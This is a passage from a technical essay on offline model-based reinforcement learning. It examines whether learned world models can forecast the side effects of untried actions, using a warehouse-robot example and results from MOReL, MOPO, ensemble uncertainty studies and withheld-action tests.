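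The same paper improves forecasts of such differences by adding random noise to a robot's commands during data collection, then training the model to reproduce how the results vary with the noise. For one model and one type of robot arm, the correlation between policies' predicted and real success rates rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Because the method needs new trials, it suits small variations on a safe action but not a first push on a loaded rack.

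Another assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar actions share *physical mechanisms*. Nam and colleagues divide the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping, and assume that within a regime each variable of the next state depends on only a few inputs. They state that the forecast for a new combination of state and action is still sound if each variable's own inputs lie within the training data for that regime and the model has learned the mechanisms correctly. A new route down an aisle meets this condition, because the crate's sway depends on speed, turning and load, which all appear in the logs. The push fails it because the logs contain no examples of contact with a rack.

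*Known structure* can replace some of the missing data. For example, elementary mechanics gives a condition for a horizontal push to tip a rigid rack instead of sliding it:

μ > b / (2h)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between the rack's feet and the floor, b is the depth of the rack and h is the height of the push. The weight cancels out. For a rack 60 cm deep and a push 50 cm above the floor, the threshold is 0.6. An engineer who measured the friction could forecast the result of a push without data from earlier pushes, assuming the load is centered and doesn't shift and the rack isn't bolted down. Many learned models build in weaker structure by representing a scene as separate objects. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to test these models on unseen combinations of objects.

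Finally, a *representation* may make a new action resemble ones the agent has tried. *H3-World* (2026) describes a video-game world model that takes commands as text, with one clause for the character and one for the camera. Of 135 valid combinations, 83 occurred in training. The paper shows the model correctly following an unseen combination whose clauses had each appeared in other combinations. But a representation can make actions seem more alike than they are. If the warehouse robot's model encodes an action as wheel speeds alone, it encodes pushing a rack and driving down an aisle identically.

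### MOReL's detector and HALT state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, turn the question of support into a yes-or-no test. Their *unknown state-action detector* marks a pair (s, a) as known only if somebody can guarantee that

D_TV( P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) ) ≤ α

where P̂ is the model's distribution over next states and P is the true one. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With α = 0.01, the model's probability that a rack is on the floor at the next step is within 1 percentage point of the truth.

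Every other pair counts as unknown, including pairs where the model is right but nobody can show it. Kidambi and colleagues say that a guarantee can come from enough nearby data or from a good representation, such as one based on physics. Whoever builds the detector must therefore choose and defend an assumption. In experiments, Kidambi and colleagues used disagreement among four separately trained models as a practical substitute, which carries no guarantee.

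MOReL then builds a pessimistic copy of the world model. A known pair leads to the state the model predicts. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. A planner looks for the best policy in this copy. In the theory, κ equals R, the largest size a reward can have, so entering HALT is as bad as the worst possible future. At a discount factor of 0.99, that future has a value of −100R.

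If the detector marks the push as unknown, the robot takes the aisle. The missing guarantee is enough to rule out the push, so the robot doesn't need to forecast a fall. The drawback is that the robot also won't nudge an empty cardboard box if it has never done so before.

The strap is a harder case. Suppose the robot can snap it just by driving through the gap. The state omits the strap and the logs contain many trips through open gaps, so the detector would probably mark the state-action pair as known. That label might be correct under the detector's definition of "known".

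### The two-sided bound

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real world and Jₚ(π) its expected return in the pessimistic copy. Let T be the number of steps before π first takes an unknown action in the real world. If the model has the right distribution of starting states, Kidambi and colleagues prove that

Jₚ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γαR / (1 − γ)²

Jₚ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2γαR / (1 − γ)² − 2R · E[γᵀ] / (1 − γ)

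The upper limit has no term for unknown actions. The copy's estimate of a policy's value can be too high only because of errors on known pairs, so a plan can't score well merely by reaching unknown pairs where the model is wrong. The lower limit shows how much too low the estimate may be. That amount is large if the policy soon takes an unknown action and zero if it never does.

The proof compares a run of the real world with a run of the learned model. On known pairs, the two agree at each step with probability at least 1 − α, so the probability that they have diverged after t steps is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. With α = 0.01, that is 18% after 20 steps. The same bound applies to the error in the forecast probability of a fall, provided that the state records falls and the plan stays within known pairs. A model that is 99% reliable at each step could therefore miss a disaster whose real probability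 is several percent.

The value bound also requires a very accurate model. At γ = 0.99, the term for model error is 19,800αR. Returns range only from −100R to 100R, a spread of 200R, so the bound is vacuous unless α is below about 0.01, and it is useful only when α is much smaller.

### The limit on every offline method

More data of the same kind shrink the error on known pairs but don't fill the gap in coverage. Kidambi and colleagues prove that this remaining loss is unavoidable. Let ε limit the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on state-action pairs absent from the data. For any γ from 0.95 up to 1, and any sufficiently small ε, there is an environment and a dataset for which every policy learned from the data alone falls short of the best policy by at least

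εR / [4(1 − γ)² · ln(1/(1 − γ))]

At γ = 0.99 this is about 543εR. The theorem allows ε up to about 0.0022, where the unavoidable loss is about 1.18R, a little over 1% of the greatest possible return of 100R.

MOReL's guaranteed bound on loss is within a logarithmic factor of this limit, but that factor is about 37 at this discount, so the gap is still wide. With unlimited data and a perfect planner, the bound is 20,000εR if every pair absent from the data counts as unknown.

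The example in the proof is another case of two worlds with the same logs. It uses a chain of about 47 states with a reward at the far end. In each state one action leads onward, but in nearly all of the states the data don't include that action. Swapping the labels of the untried actions changes which one leads onward without changing the dataset, so no method can learn the way along the chain from the data.

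The example also shows how an average can hide bad outcomes. The loss of 1.18R is an average over all runs. When ε is at its largest, about 95% of runs start at the rewarding end, where the data show what to do and the agent doesn't have to lose anything. The other 5% start at the wrong end, and for those runs alone the bound implies an average loss of at least 25R, out of the roughly 63R the best policy would have earned. The theorem doesn't limit how bad a single event can be, and it counts only reward, not side effects.

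Kidambi and colleagues also tested how much the source of the data matters by comparing two datasets of the same size, one collected by an untrained policy acting at random and the other by a partly trained policy. MOReL's return on HalfCheetah was 2,698 with the random data and 6,028 with the other dataset, and the random data gave lower returns on all four simulated bodies. Random actions seldom take a body through the states that a good runner visits.

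### How far models have reached beyond their data

The limit applies to the worst case, and learned models sometimes do well on behavior that their data don't show. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *MOPO* with recordings of two simulated bodies that had learned to run forward. They kept the recordings but changed the rewards, so that HalfCheetah had to jump while running and the four-legged Ant had to run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO learns a world model from the recordings and lowers the reward where it estimates that the model is unreliable.

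| New task | Average logged episode | Best logged episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah jumps while running | −1,023 | 1,809 | 4,017 |
| Ant runs at 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| Ant runs at 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| Ant runs at 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| Ant runs at 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

MOPO's return was more than double the best logged return on the jumping task and 9% above the best logged return on the task of running at a 30-degree angle. Both tasks required only mild extrapolation. The body, the ground and the physics stayed the same, and the recordings contain everything the bodies did in a million steps of training, from early flailing to practiced running, probably including many hops and sideways steps.

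The 30-degree task is also close to the original one. Apart from a small penalty for effort, its reward is the Ant's speed in the new direction, and an Ant running straight ahead already gets 87% (cos 30°) of its forward speed. That share falls to 71% at 45 degrees, 50% at 60 and zero at 90, and MOPO's results relative to the best logged episode also get worse as the angle grows. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO can't generalize to tasks that need states completely outside the data.

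An agent can beat the best logged episode without forecasting an untried action. Jeen (2024) explains in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner can join good stretches of different episodes into a path that no single episode contains. Every action on that path may already be in the data.

In one experiment, Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset, then tested whether an agent trained on it could reach two goals. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal. A version that lowered the estimated value of actions absent from the data reached both. It did so using moves that the data contained, so its success doesn't show whether it could have forecast the effects of a leftward move.

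The same caution applies to recent results with robots. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested a model on 10 tasks absent from its training, including ironing and untying shoelaces. The model completed 39.5% of the work on average, while comparison models trained from scratch completed under 1%. *World Action Planner* (2026) reports success rates of 78% on two novel simulated tasks and 65% on two novel tasks with a real robot. Both papers give strong evidence that such systems can do useful tasks they weren't trained on. But the scores measure progress on the task, which a robot can complete without predicting the side effects.

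Some newer tests measure the forecast itself. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports a test in which its world model, *Dreamer 4*, was trained without any action labels from two regions of the video game Minecraft, the Nether and the End. On two measures of image quality, it still reached 76% and 80% of the scores of a model trained with every label. The game's controls transferred impressively to these regions. But the model had labels for the same controls elsewhere, so the test covers familiar actions in a new place, like driving in a new aisle, more than untried actions, like pushing a rack for the first time.

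When Hansen and Wang withheld 10 tasks entirely, including their images, the model's forecasts were much worse. Its predicted video scored 12.5 decibels lower than a video that repeated the last frame, so its squared error was roughly 18 times as large. Yet planning with the same model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for random actions. A model can evidently be of some use for planning even when its forecasts are far too inaccurate for predicting damage.

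Much of the error came from the part of the model that encodes images. After further training of the whole model on 50 episodes of human play per task, its forecasts beat the repeated frame by 3.9 decibels. A modest amount of data from the new tasks made a large difference, but people had to perform those tasks to collect it.

### Sorting the candidate actions

An action is *covered* if the data contain enough similar cases, *reachable* if a stated and tested assumption connects it to the data, and *unsupported* otherwise. The following procedure classifies each action separately for each harm, because an action may be covered for one harm and unsupported for another.

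1. Name the harm and find the state variable that would register it. If there is none, the action is unsupported, however large the logs are.
2. For each step of the plan, count the logged transitions that are close to it in state and action together. If there are many at every step, the action is covered.
3. If there are few or none, write down the assumption that would justify a forecast and the inputs it depends on. Check that the data contain those inputs in the same physical regime, or that somebody has measured them.
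4. Test the assumption by withholding a comparable class of action from training and forecasting it. For example, train a model without any left turns under load, then compare its forecasts with the recorded ones.
5. If the assumption fails the test, or if no comparable class exists and nothing else supports it, the action is unsupported. Treat it as MOReL treats an unknown pair.

The data cover carrying the crate around by the other aisle, because the robot has done it often, the state includes the crate's position, and the logs would show a dropped crate. Rare accidents could still be missing from the data. If n independent trips have passed without an accident, the accident rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 such trips rule out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000 but not a rate of 1 in 10,000.

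Pushing the rack passes the first step, but the present logs don't support a forecast of it, because withholding left turns would not test predictions about contact. The push could become supported if the warehouse obtained records of other robots pushing similar racks, or if an engineer measured the friction and confirmed that the rack is not bolted down and its load is centered and secure. The forecast should then include those conditions, because one loose pallet on the top shelf would invalidate it.

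Cutting the strap fails the check at the first step. Even if the robot had a sensor for straps and a variable for the stack's stability, the action would still be unsupported without records of unstrapped stacks or a tested rule for when they fall.

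## Measuring the model's error on actions it has not seen

If the data do not directly cover an action, nobody can directly measure the error in its forecast, because nobody has observed the outcome. One way to estimate the error is to train several models and see how much their forecasts disagree. Another is to keep some known outcomes out of the training data and compare the forecasts with them.

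### Three estimates from an ensemble

An *ensemble* consists of several models trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. For state s and action a, model i of N predicts an average next state μᵢ and a covariance matrix Cᵢ, which describes the predicted spread around that average. MOPO and MOReL, the offline methods described earlier, each reduce these outputs to a single number u(s, a). A third measure is the standard deviation of the whole ensemble.

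MOPO: u = maxᵢ ‖Cᵢ‖_F

MOReL: u = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

Ensemble deviation: u = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)² ]

Here ‖C‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of C. The last formula is for a single variable, where σᵢ is the standard deviation that model i predicts and μ̄ is the average of the models' predictions.

MOPO uses the largest variance that any model in the ensemble predicts, which is nominally aleatoric uncertainty. MOReL uses the largest disagreement between any two models, which is epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble deviation combines both kinds of uncertainty, and its terms match those of the variance formula given earlier.

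Suppose four models forecast how far the rack will tilt after a push.

| | Models disagree | Models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted tilts | 0°, 0°, 1°, 15° | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| Predicted standard deviations | 1°, 1°, 1°, 3° | 0.1° each |
| MOPO's measure (squared degrees) | 9 | 0.01 |
| MOReL's measure | 15° | 0° |
| Ensemble deviation | 6.6° | 0.1° |

If the rack falls flat, the forecasts in the right-hand column are wrong by 90°, and all three measures are close to zero.

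The predicted variances also depend on how the models were trained. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the code of RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot. RWM-U's training loss is the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a true value y, the expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero, no matter how noisy the outcomes are. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error of a one-step forecast. RWM-U uses only the disagreement between models in its penalty, but a method that relied on the predicted variance would have had almost no warning of the model's errors.

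### How well the estimates track the true error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six measures on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In their transfer test, they trained models on data from one policy and measured the models' prediction error on data from other policies.

The other test used policies that exploit the model's errors. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned model with no penalty for uncertainty, then picked the five whose return the model overestimated most. They generated imagined runs with these policies, loaded each imagined state and action into the physics simulator, and compared the simulator's next state with the model's. This test is harder because the policies had learned to visit states where the model's predictions were too optimistic.

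The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the true squared error. A value of 1 means the measure ranks all the cases in the same order as the true error does, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the error.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
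| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One model's divergence from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble deviation was the best or tied for best in every column, though its lead over the MOPO and MOReL measures was small. These simulated bodies move deterministically, so any variance the models predict comes from their own poor fit. That may be why MOPO's measure, which is nominally of aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the environment), did almost as well as the others.

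The fall from 0.82 to 0.61 in HalfCheetah matters more, because a planner looking for easy ways past a rack also favors actions whose outcomes the model predicts to be better than they are. The fall is not inevitable, since Hopper's figure stayed at 0.79. Even in the transfer test, the ordinary linear correlation for the ensemble deviation was only 0.64 in HalfCheetah and 0.56 in Hopper, so the deviation ranked the errors better than it estimated their size.

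### Model error and distance from the data

Within a single imagined run, the errors tended to come in short spikes, so Lu and colleagues also tested each measure as an alarm, first for large model errors and then for states and actions far from the training data. The table gives two scores for the ensemble deviation. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen spike gets a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary step. The second is average precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different alarm thresholds.

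| What counts as a spike | Alarm for model error | Alarm for distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% | 0.90, precision 0.55 | 0.79, precision 0.38 |
| Highest 5% | 0.91, precision 0.40 | 0.83, precision 0.31 |
| Highest 1% | 0.93, precision 0.25 | 0.90, precision 0.18 |

Ensemble deviation detected model error better than distance from the training data did, although the gap was small for the most extreme cases. In one run, the model's forecast was badly wrong for a step that closely resembled the training data but accurate for a later step far from it. Lu and colleagues link the weaker performance of the distance measure to *feature collapse*, in which a network gives very different inputs almost the same internal representation.

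They see this as an advantage, since a policy can learn from accurate forecasts of situations outside the data. But it also means that agreement between models does not show that the data cover a situation. If the models agree about pushing a rack but the logs contain no contact with racks, the data still do not support a forecast.

The precision scores also show that a measure can rank errors well and still give mostly false alarms. With spikes defined as the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble deviation was higher at a spike than at an ordinary step 93% of the time, but on average only about a quarter of its alarms were correct.

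The spikes led Lu and colleagues to recommend longer rollouts with larger penalties. A model's predictions often recover after a spike, so a long simulation can still be useful if the penalty is high at the bad steps. MOPO had used rollouts of 1 or 5 steps and penalty weights of 1 or 5. With 20-step rollouts, the ensemble deviation and an automatically adjusted weight, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets rose from 34.2 to 49.0. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset raised the average to 65.2, with rollouts of up to 47 steps and weights of up to 39.

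These scores are average returns, so a method can still score well even if it topples a rack on rare occasions. Lu and colleagues also found that MOReL's released code omits the HALT state that its guarantee depends on, so its benchmark scores are weak evidence for that part of the method.

### Why models can agree and still be wrong

All the models in an ensemble learn from the same logs, so they can all wrongly predict that a rack never moves. Nothing in the training pushes them toward different forecasts of a collision.

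*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes what happens where the data don't settle the answer. In a simple linear case, training leaves part of each model's random starting weights unchanged, and that remainder produces the disagreement. For a new input x, let Px be the part of x that lies in directions the training data never vary. The variance of the models' predictions and the correct epistemic variance are

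disagreement: α² ‖Px‖²

correct variance: τ² ‖Px‖²

where α is the scale of the starting weights and τ is the spread of weights that seemed plausible before training. If α is a tenth of τ, the disagreement variance is 1% of what it should be. A programmer usually chooses α to make training run smoothly, so the amount of disagreement about an untried action can be almost arbitrary.

Training an ensemble's networks from different starting weights may not make their predictions vary much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently initialized networks converged to very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on models that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates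 even when their shared prediction is wrong.

Sharing parameters between models makes this worse. The five models in RWM-U have 89% of their parameters in common. Singh found that their disagreement ranked errors very well over 100 steps, with a correlation of 0.90, but was far too small. An interval of one standard deviation should contain about 68% of outcomes, but it contained 16% at one step and 4.6% at 100 steps.

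On a small held-out sample, the squared one-step error of fully independent models was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 7.6 times for models with a shared network. Rescaling the disagreement at each forecast length brought the share of outcomes within the released model's one-standard-deviation intervals close to the expected 68%. At 100 steps, the two-standard-deviation intervals still contained only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, because very large errors, which matter most for side effects, were more common than in a normal distribution.

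Even ranking predictions by model disagreement can fail on unfamiliar actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five versions of a model that predicts changes in image features. The correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task and 0.027 when the actions were random. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem in long forecasts. An image-based model's predictions can drift toward familiar situations, and the disagreement then shrinks although the predicted body position is still wrong.

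An obvious alternative is to measure the distance from the data directly. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the average distance to the k nearest logged examples:

u(s, a) = (1/k) Σᵢ d((s, a), (sᵢ, aᵢ))

Ordinary distance is a poor choice for d, since two images can differ in many pixels and still show nearly the same situation. The method therefore learns a distance based on how much the predicted next state changes between two points. It led to better policies than ensembles did on several benchmarks.

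In Vakalis's tests on two other kinds of model, a simpler distance correlated with error at 0.52 and 0.14, compared with 0.78 and 0.42 for ensemble disagreement. Averaging the two measures did slightly worse than disagreement alone, so distance is more useful as a separate check on coverage than as an estimate of error.

If the state omits a variable, as it omits the strap, adding more models or using a better distance does not help. Singh, following earlier work, calls this kind of error *model inadequacy* and notes that disagreement among models cannot measure it.

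### Predicting a state and predicting a difference

An impact penalty compares a future in which the agent acts with one in which it does nothing. If e(a) is the model's error when the agent takes action a, and e(∅) its error when the agent does nothing, the error in the predicted difference is

e(a) − e(∅)

Suppose a warehouse contains 50 objects and a push moves one rack by 30 cm. One model places every object 3 cm too far to the left, whatever the robot does. Its average error is 3 cm, but the errors cancel when its predictions with and without the push are subtracted, so it predicts the effect of the push exactly. Another model predicts every position correctly, except that it leaves the rack in place after the push. Its average error after the push is only 0.6 cm, even though it misses the push's entire effect.

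*AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of a model that always predicts no change. Its average squared error equals the average squared change per step, which can be tiny, but its forecast is the same for every action. To prevent this, Qiu, Chen and colleagues train the model so that a second network can recover the action from the predicted change. In a simulated task of moving a cube from difficult starting positions, this and a related change to the model raised success from 3.7% to 52.0%. Ranking the models by prediction error on recorded actions did not give the same order as ranking them by success rate.

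Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate the two kinds of error exactly. They restore the same simulator state many times and try K different action sequences from it. Let pⱼ be the predicted result of sequence j and zⱼ the real one, with averages p̄ and z̄ over all the sequences. Then

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

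The first term on the right is the error common to all the actions, and the second is the error in the predicted differences between them.

Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four tasks, using 256 starting states per task and 300 action sequences per state. The common error was larger than the action-specific error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the action-specific error left more total error but improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the common error did. Correcting only the common error had no statistically significant advantage in any combination. In a separate study with a fifth model, correcting the common error worked better on two tasks. Common error can affect choices when the planner scores actions by squared distance to a goal, because shifting every predicted outcome by the same amount can change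 their distances to the goal by different amounts.

Min and colleagues also explain why training on squared error can make a model understate what actions do. If the predicted differences between actions point in a partly wrong direction, making them smaller can reduce the loss. When the cosine between the predicted and true differences is 0.3, predicting differences at 30% of their true size gives the lowest error. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, further training with squared error reduced the predicted differences from 71% to 25% of their true size in forecasts of 100 simulator steps. A warehouse model with the same fault could understate the impact of every push.

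### How low error leads to poor choices

The clearest comparison comes from *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026), which also uses the T-shaped block. Pandya trained one set of models on 164 demonstrations and another on a mixture of demonstrations and simulated outcomes of slightly different actions. Each figure is an average over 15 training runs.

| Test | Demonstrations only | With simulated variations |
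|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Error in the block's position after random actions | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and true cost of 256 possible plans | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Extra cost of the chosen plan compared with the best | 7.56 | 2.77 |

The difference between the two sets does not show up on the recorded actions. On random actions, assuming that the agent had done nothing gave an error of 0.023, and the models trained only on demonstrations did slightly worse than that.

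Vakalis found a more severe version of this fault by comparing the real and predicted effects of matched actions on the speed of a simulated runner. Vakalis first confirmed that the runner's current speed could be read from the model's internal state and that the actions had detectable real effects. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting no effect, three versions of one model scored between −6.3 and −3.4. Their predicted effects on speed were about twice the size of the real effects and nearly unrelated to them in direction. Another kind of model scored close to zero because it predicted almost no effect, so impact forecasts can be too small as well as too large.

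Accurate reward predictions don't guarantee accurate predictions of an action's other effects, either. In another of Vakalis's tests, the largest of five versions of a model predicted reward almost as well as the best version but had the largest error in predicting how actions changed the runner's state.

Other 2026 studies found similar gaps. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans at four levels of difference from the training data, and the errors largely overlapped at every level. In *MA-WAM* (2026), a model picked the better of two possible actions from the same state 58% to 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) searched for and found actions that a model matched to a recorded outcome better than the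 action that had caused it. When run in the simulator, these actions led to different outcomes from the recorded one.

A wrong ranking is sometimes harmless. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a case in which an arbitrarily small error reverses the order of two actions, but the mistake matters little because their true values are almost equal. *Action Representation for Spatial Generalization in Robot World Models* (2026) points out that a model can also order most pairs of actions correctly and still choose a bad one if its errors are concentrated near the best action. A model that forecasts side effects needs to catch the few actions with a large impact, and neither average error nor average ranking shows whether it does.

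### A withheld-action test for side effects

The studies above mostly measure whether a model helps with its task. The same method, restoring a simulator state and trying different actions from it, can test forecasts of side effects:

1. Define the impact measure, the length of the forecast and the threshold for a large impact before seeing any results.
2. Choose a class of actions that resembles the untried action in how it could cause harm, such as pushing any free-standing object. Remove every example from the training data, including accidental pushes and later scenes that show a fallen object.
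3. Train the models on what remains.
4. In the simulator, save a starting state and run the withheld action. Restore the state and run the same length of time with no action. The difference is the true impact.
5. Get the models' forecasts for both cases from the same starting state, and calculate the predicted impact.
6. Count the large impacts that the forecast missed separately from the small ones that set off a false alarm.

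Each model in the ensemble should make both forecasts, so that errors common to the two can cancel before anyone measures the disagreement between models. Vakalis also checked that the relevant variable can be read from the model's state. This check is worthwhile because, if the variable can't be read, a low forecast impact isn't evidence that the real impact is low.

Suppose the test has 1,000 trials, and a rack or stack falls in 40 of them. The table compares three rules for raising an alarm, where u is the ensemble deviation of the forecast impact.

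| Rule | Large impacts caught | Large impacts missed | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 40 | 0 | 96.0% |
| Forecast impact is above the threshold | 30 | 10 | 48 | 94.2% |
| Forecast impact plus 2u is above the threshold | 38 | 2 | 192 | 80.6% |

If the goal is to avoid falling racks, ranking the rules by overall accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order. The second rule misses 25% of the large impacts and raises a false alarm in 5% of the harmless trials. Adding 2u cuts the misses to 5% but raises the false-alarm rate to 20%. That change avoids 8 misses but adds 144 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. It clearly is when a false alarm means a detour of one aisle and a miss means a load falling on somebody.

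### How many large impacts a test needs

A model with no misses may simply have faced too few large impacts. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent large impacts is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Large impacts tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
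|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Only trials with large impacts count toward n. If 4% of trials end in a fall, a test needs about 1,475 trials to produce 59 falls and about 7,475 to produce 299. Testers can save time by choosing starting states in which falls are likely, but they then need a separate, representative sample to measure false alarms. The chosen states should also produce some falls that are hard to predict, such as a stack that topples several seconds after the push.

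The trials must also be independent. Singh counts only non-overlapping stretches of robot data, and four such stretches are too few for any comparison to reach the usual standard of significance. Similarly, 300 pushes on one rack from slightly different angles provide much less evidence than 300 pushes on different racks with different loads. The simulation platform built by Maes and colleagues can vary properties such as mass and friction, which makes it easier to produce varied trials.

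Even 299 successes in one class of action are weak evidence about another class. A model might forecast pushes on bins and trolleys well but fail on tall racks. Testers can withhold several classes in turn, but each class then counts as one case. By the same formula, a model that passes on five randomly chosen classes could still fail on up to 45% of such classes.

The simulator also has to reproduce the harm. It can show that a model is wrong about friction or balance only if its own physics is right about them. In a simulated warehouse without straps, a forecast that cutting a strap does no harm would count as correct.

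## Rolling the forecast forward to delayed effects

Some harm happens long after the action that causes it. Suppose the warehouse robot frees its forks by leaving its crate on a moving belt. The belt moves 10 cm per step and ends after 6 m, so the crate drops off the end and breaks 60 steps later. A forecast of only the next state misses this harm because the crate is still intact at that point.

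An inaction rollout includes the break only if it runs long enough, and the nine-step rollouts in the AUP gridworlds would be too short. The discounted sum that Krakovna and colleagues use has no cutoff, but it gives later differences less weight. If nobody can repair the crate, a break k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of an immediate one. At 60 steps, that is 55% with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.2% with 0.9, so a low discount factor also removes nearly all of the penalty for a long-delayed break.

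*Low impact agency* considers letting the agent commit to a plan for a fixed number of steps, then comparing the plan with inaction over the same period. The plan can include undoing a temporary effect, such as closing a door the robot had to open. But the agent may also undo something useful within that period, and the penalty doesn't count any harm after the period ends.

Longer forecasts accumulate more error. If the model learned a belt speed of 9.5 cm per step, its forecast is 5 mm off after one step and 30 cm off after 60. By then the real crate is on the floor, but the predicted crate is still on the belt and doesn't fall until step 64. A penalty that compares the two futures only at step 60 misses the break.

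### How errors grow

The belt example is mild because each step adds the same error. In general, a model also carries forward the error in the state it starts from, and may enlarge it. If every one-step prediction is within ε of the truth, and one step of the model multiplies the gap between two states by at most L, then after H steps

error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is simply Hε. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this kind of growth as the standard account of compounding error. With a one-step error of 1 mm, the limits after 60 steps are:

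| L | Example | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Guide rails push the crate back to the center of the belt | 1 cm |
| 1 | The crate rides on a plain belt | 6 cm |
| 1.1 | A tall stack has begun to lean | 3 m |

Side effects often involve motion that amplifies small differences, such as falling, spilling or rolling away. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* likewise describes compounding error as especially severe where there is a lot of contact between objects. It lists several remedies, none of which eliminates the problem. One is to correct the forecast periodically with new observations. That works well for steering, but a robot deciding whether to put a crate on a belt needs the forecast before those observations exist.

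A low average error on the logs doesn't limit how fast error grows over a multi-step forecast. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) analyzes models that predict a compressed state by a linear rule. Actions push the state away from the region covered by the data, where the one-step error is larger, and later steps carry that error forward. In well-behaved cases, the total error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Other models amplify errors faster than that for a while, even if the errors would eventually die out.

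A model can also look accurate for dozens of steps and then fail. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two models of a four-legged robot on a recording withheld from training. The baseline model used a fixed rollout length of 8 steps, and the other used uncertainty to set the length. For the first 32 steps, both predicted the joint angles to within about 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees), so a test that stopped there would have found little difference between them. By step 96, the baseline's predicted body had collapsed, while the other model was still only about 0.08 radians off at step 160.

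Predicting several steps at once reduces the number of times a model uses its own predictions as input. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the state after a sequence of 1, 5, 10 or 25 actions. Over a 100-step recording of a robot solving a puzzle, the one-step model's error kept growing, but error grew much less with longer sequences. With sequences of 10 actions, their method solved 99% of the tasks in a large puzzle and 30% of those with eight cubes. No earlier model-based method they tested exceeded 1% on either.

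The same method scored zero when a simulated humanoid had to walk through a giant maze, where a method without a world model scored 82%. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the abrupt contacts involved in walking.

Their approach is also of limited use for untried actions. It generates action sequences that imitate the logs and picks the one with the highest predicted value, so the model seldom has to predict the effects of an unfamiliar action. And a model that jumps ten steps ahead may miss a brief harm in between. If the robot bumps into someone at step 4, the positions at step 10 may show no sign of it.

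### The telescoping lemma

The error in a predicted state differs from the error in a predicted return. Yu and colleagues use the *telescoping lemma* in their analysis of MOPO to relate the error in predicted return to one-step errors.

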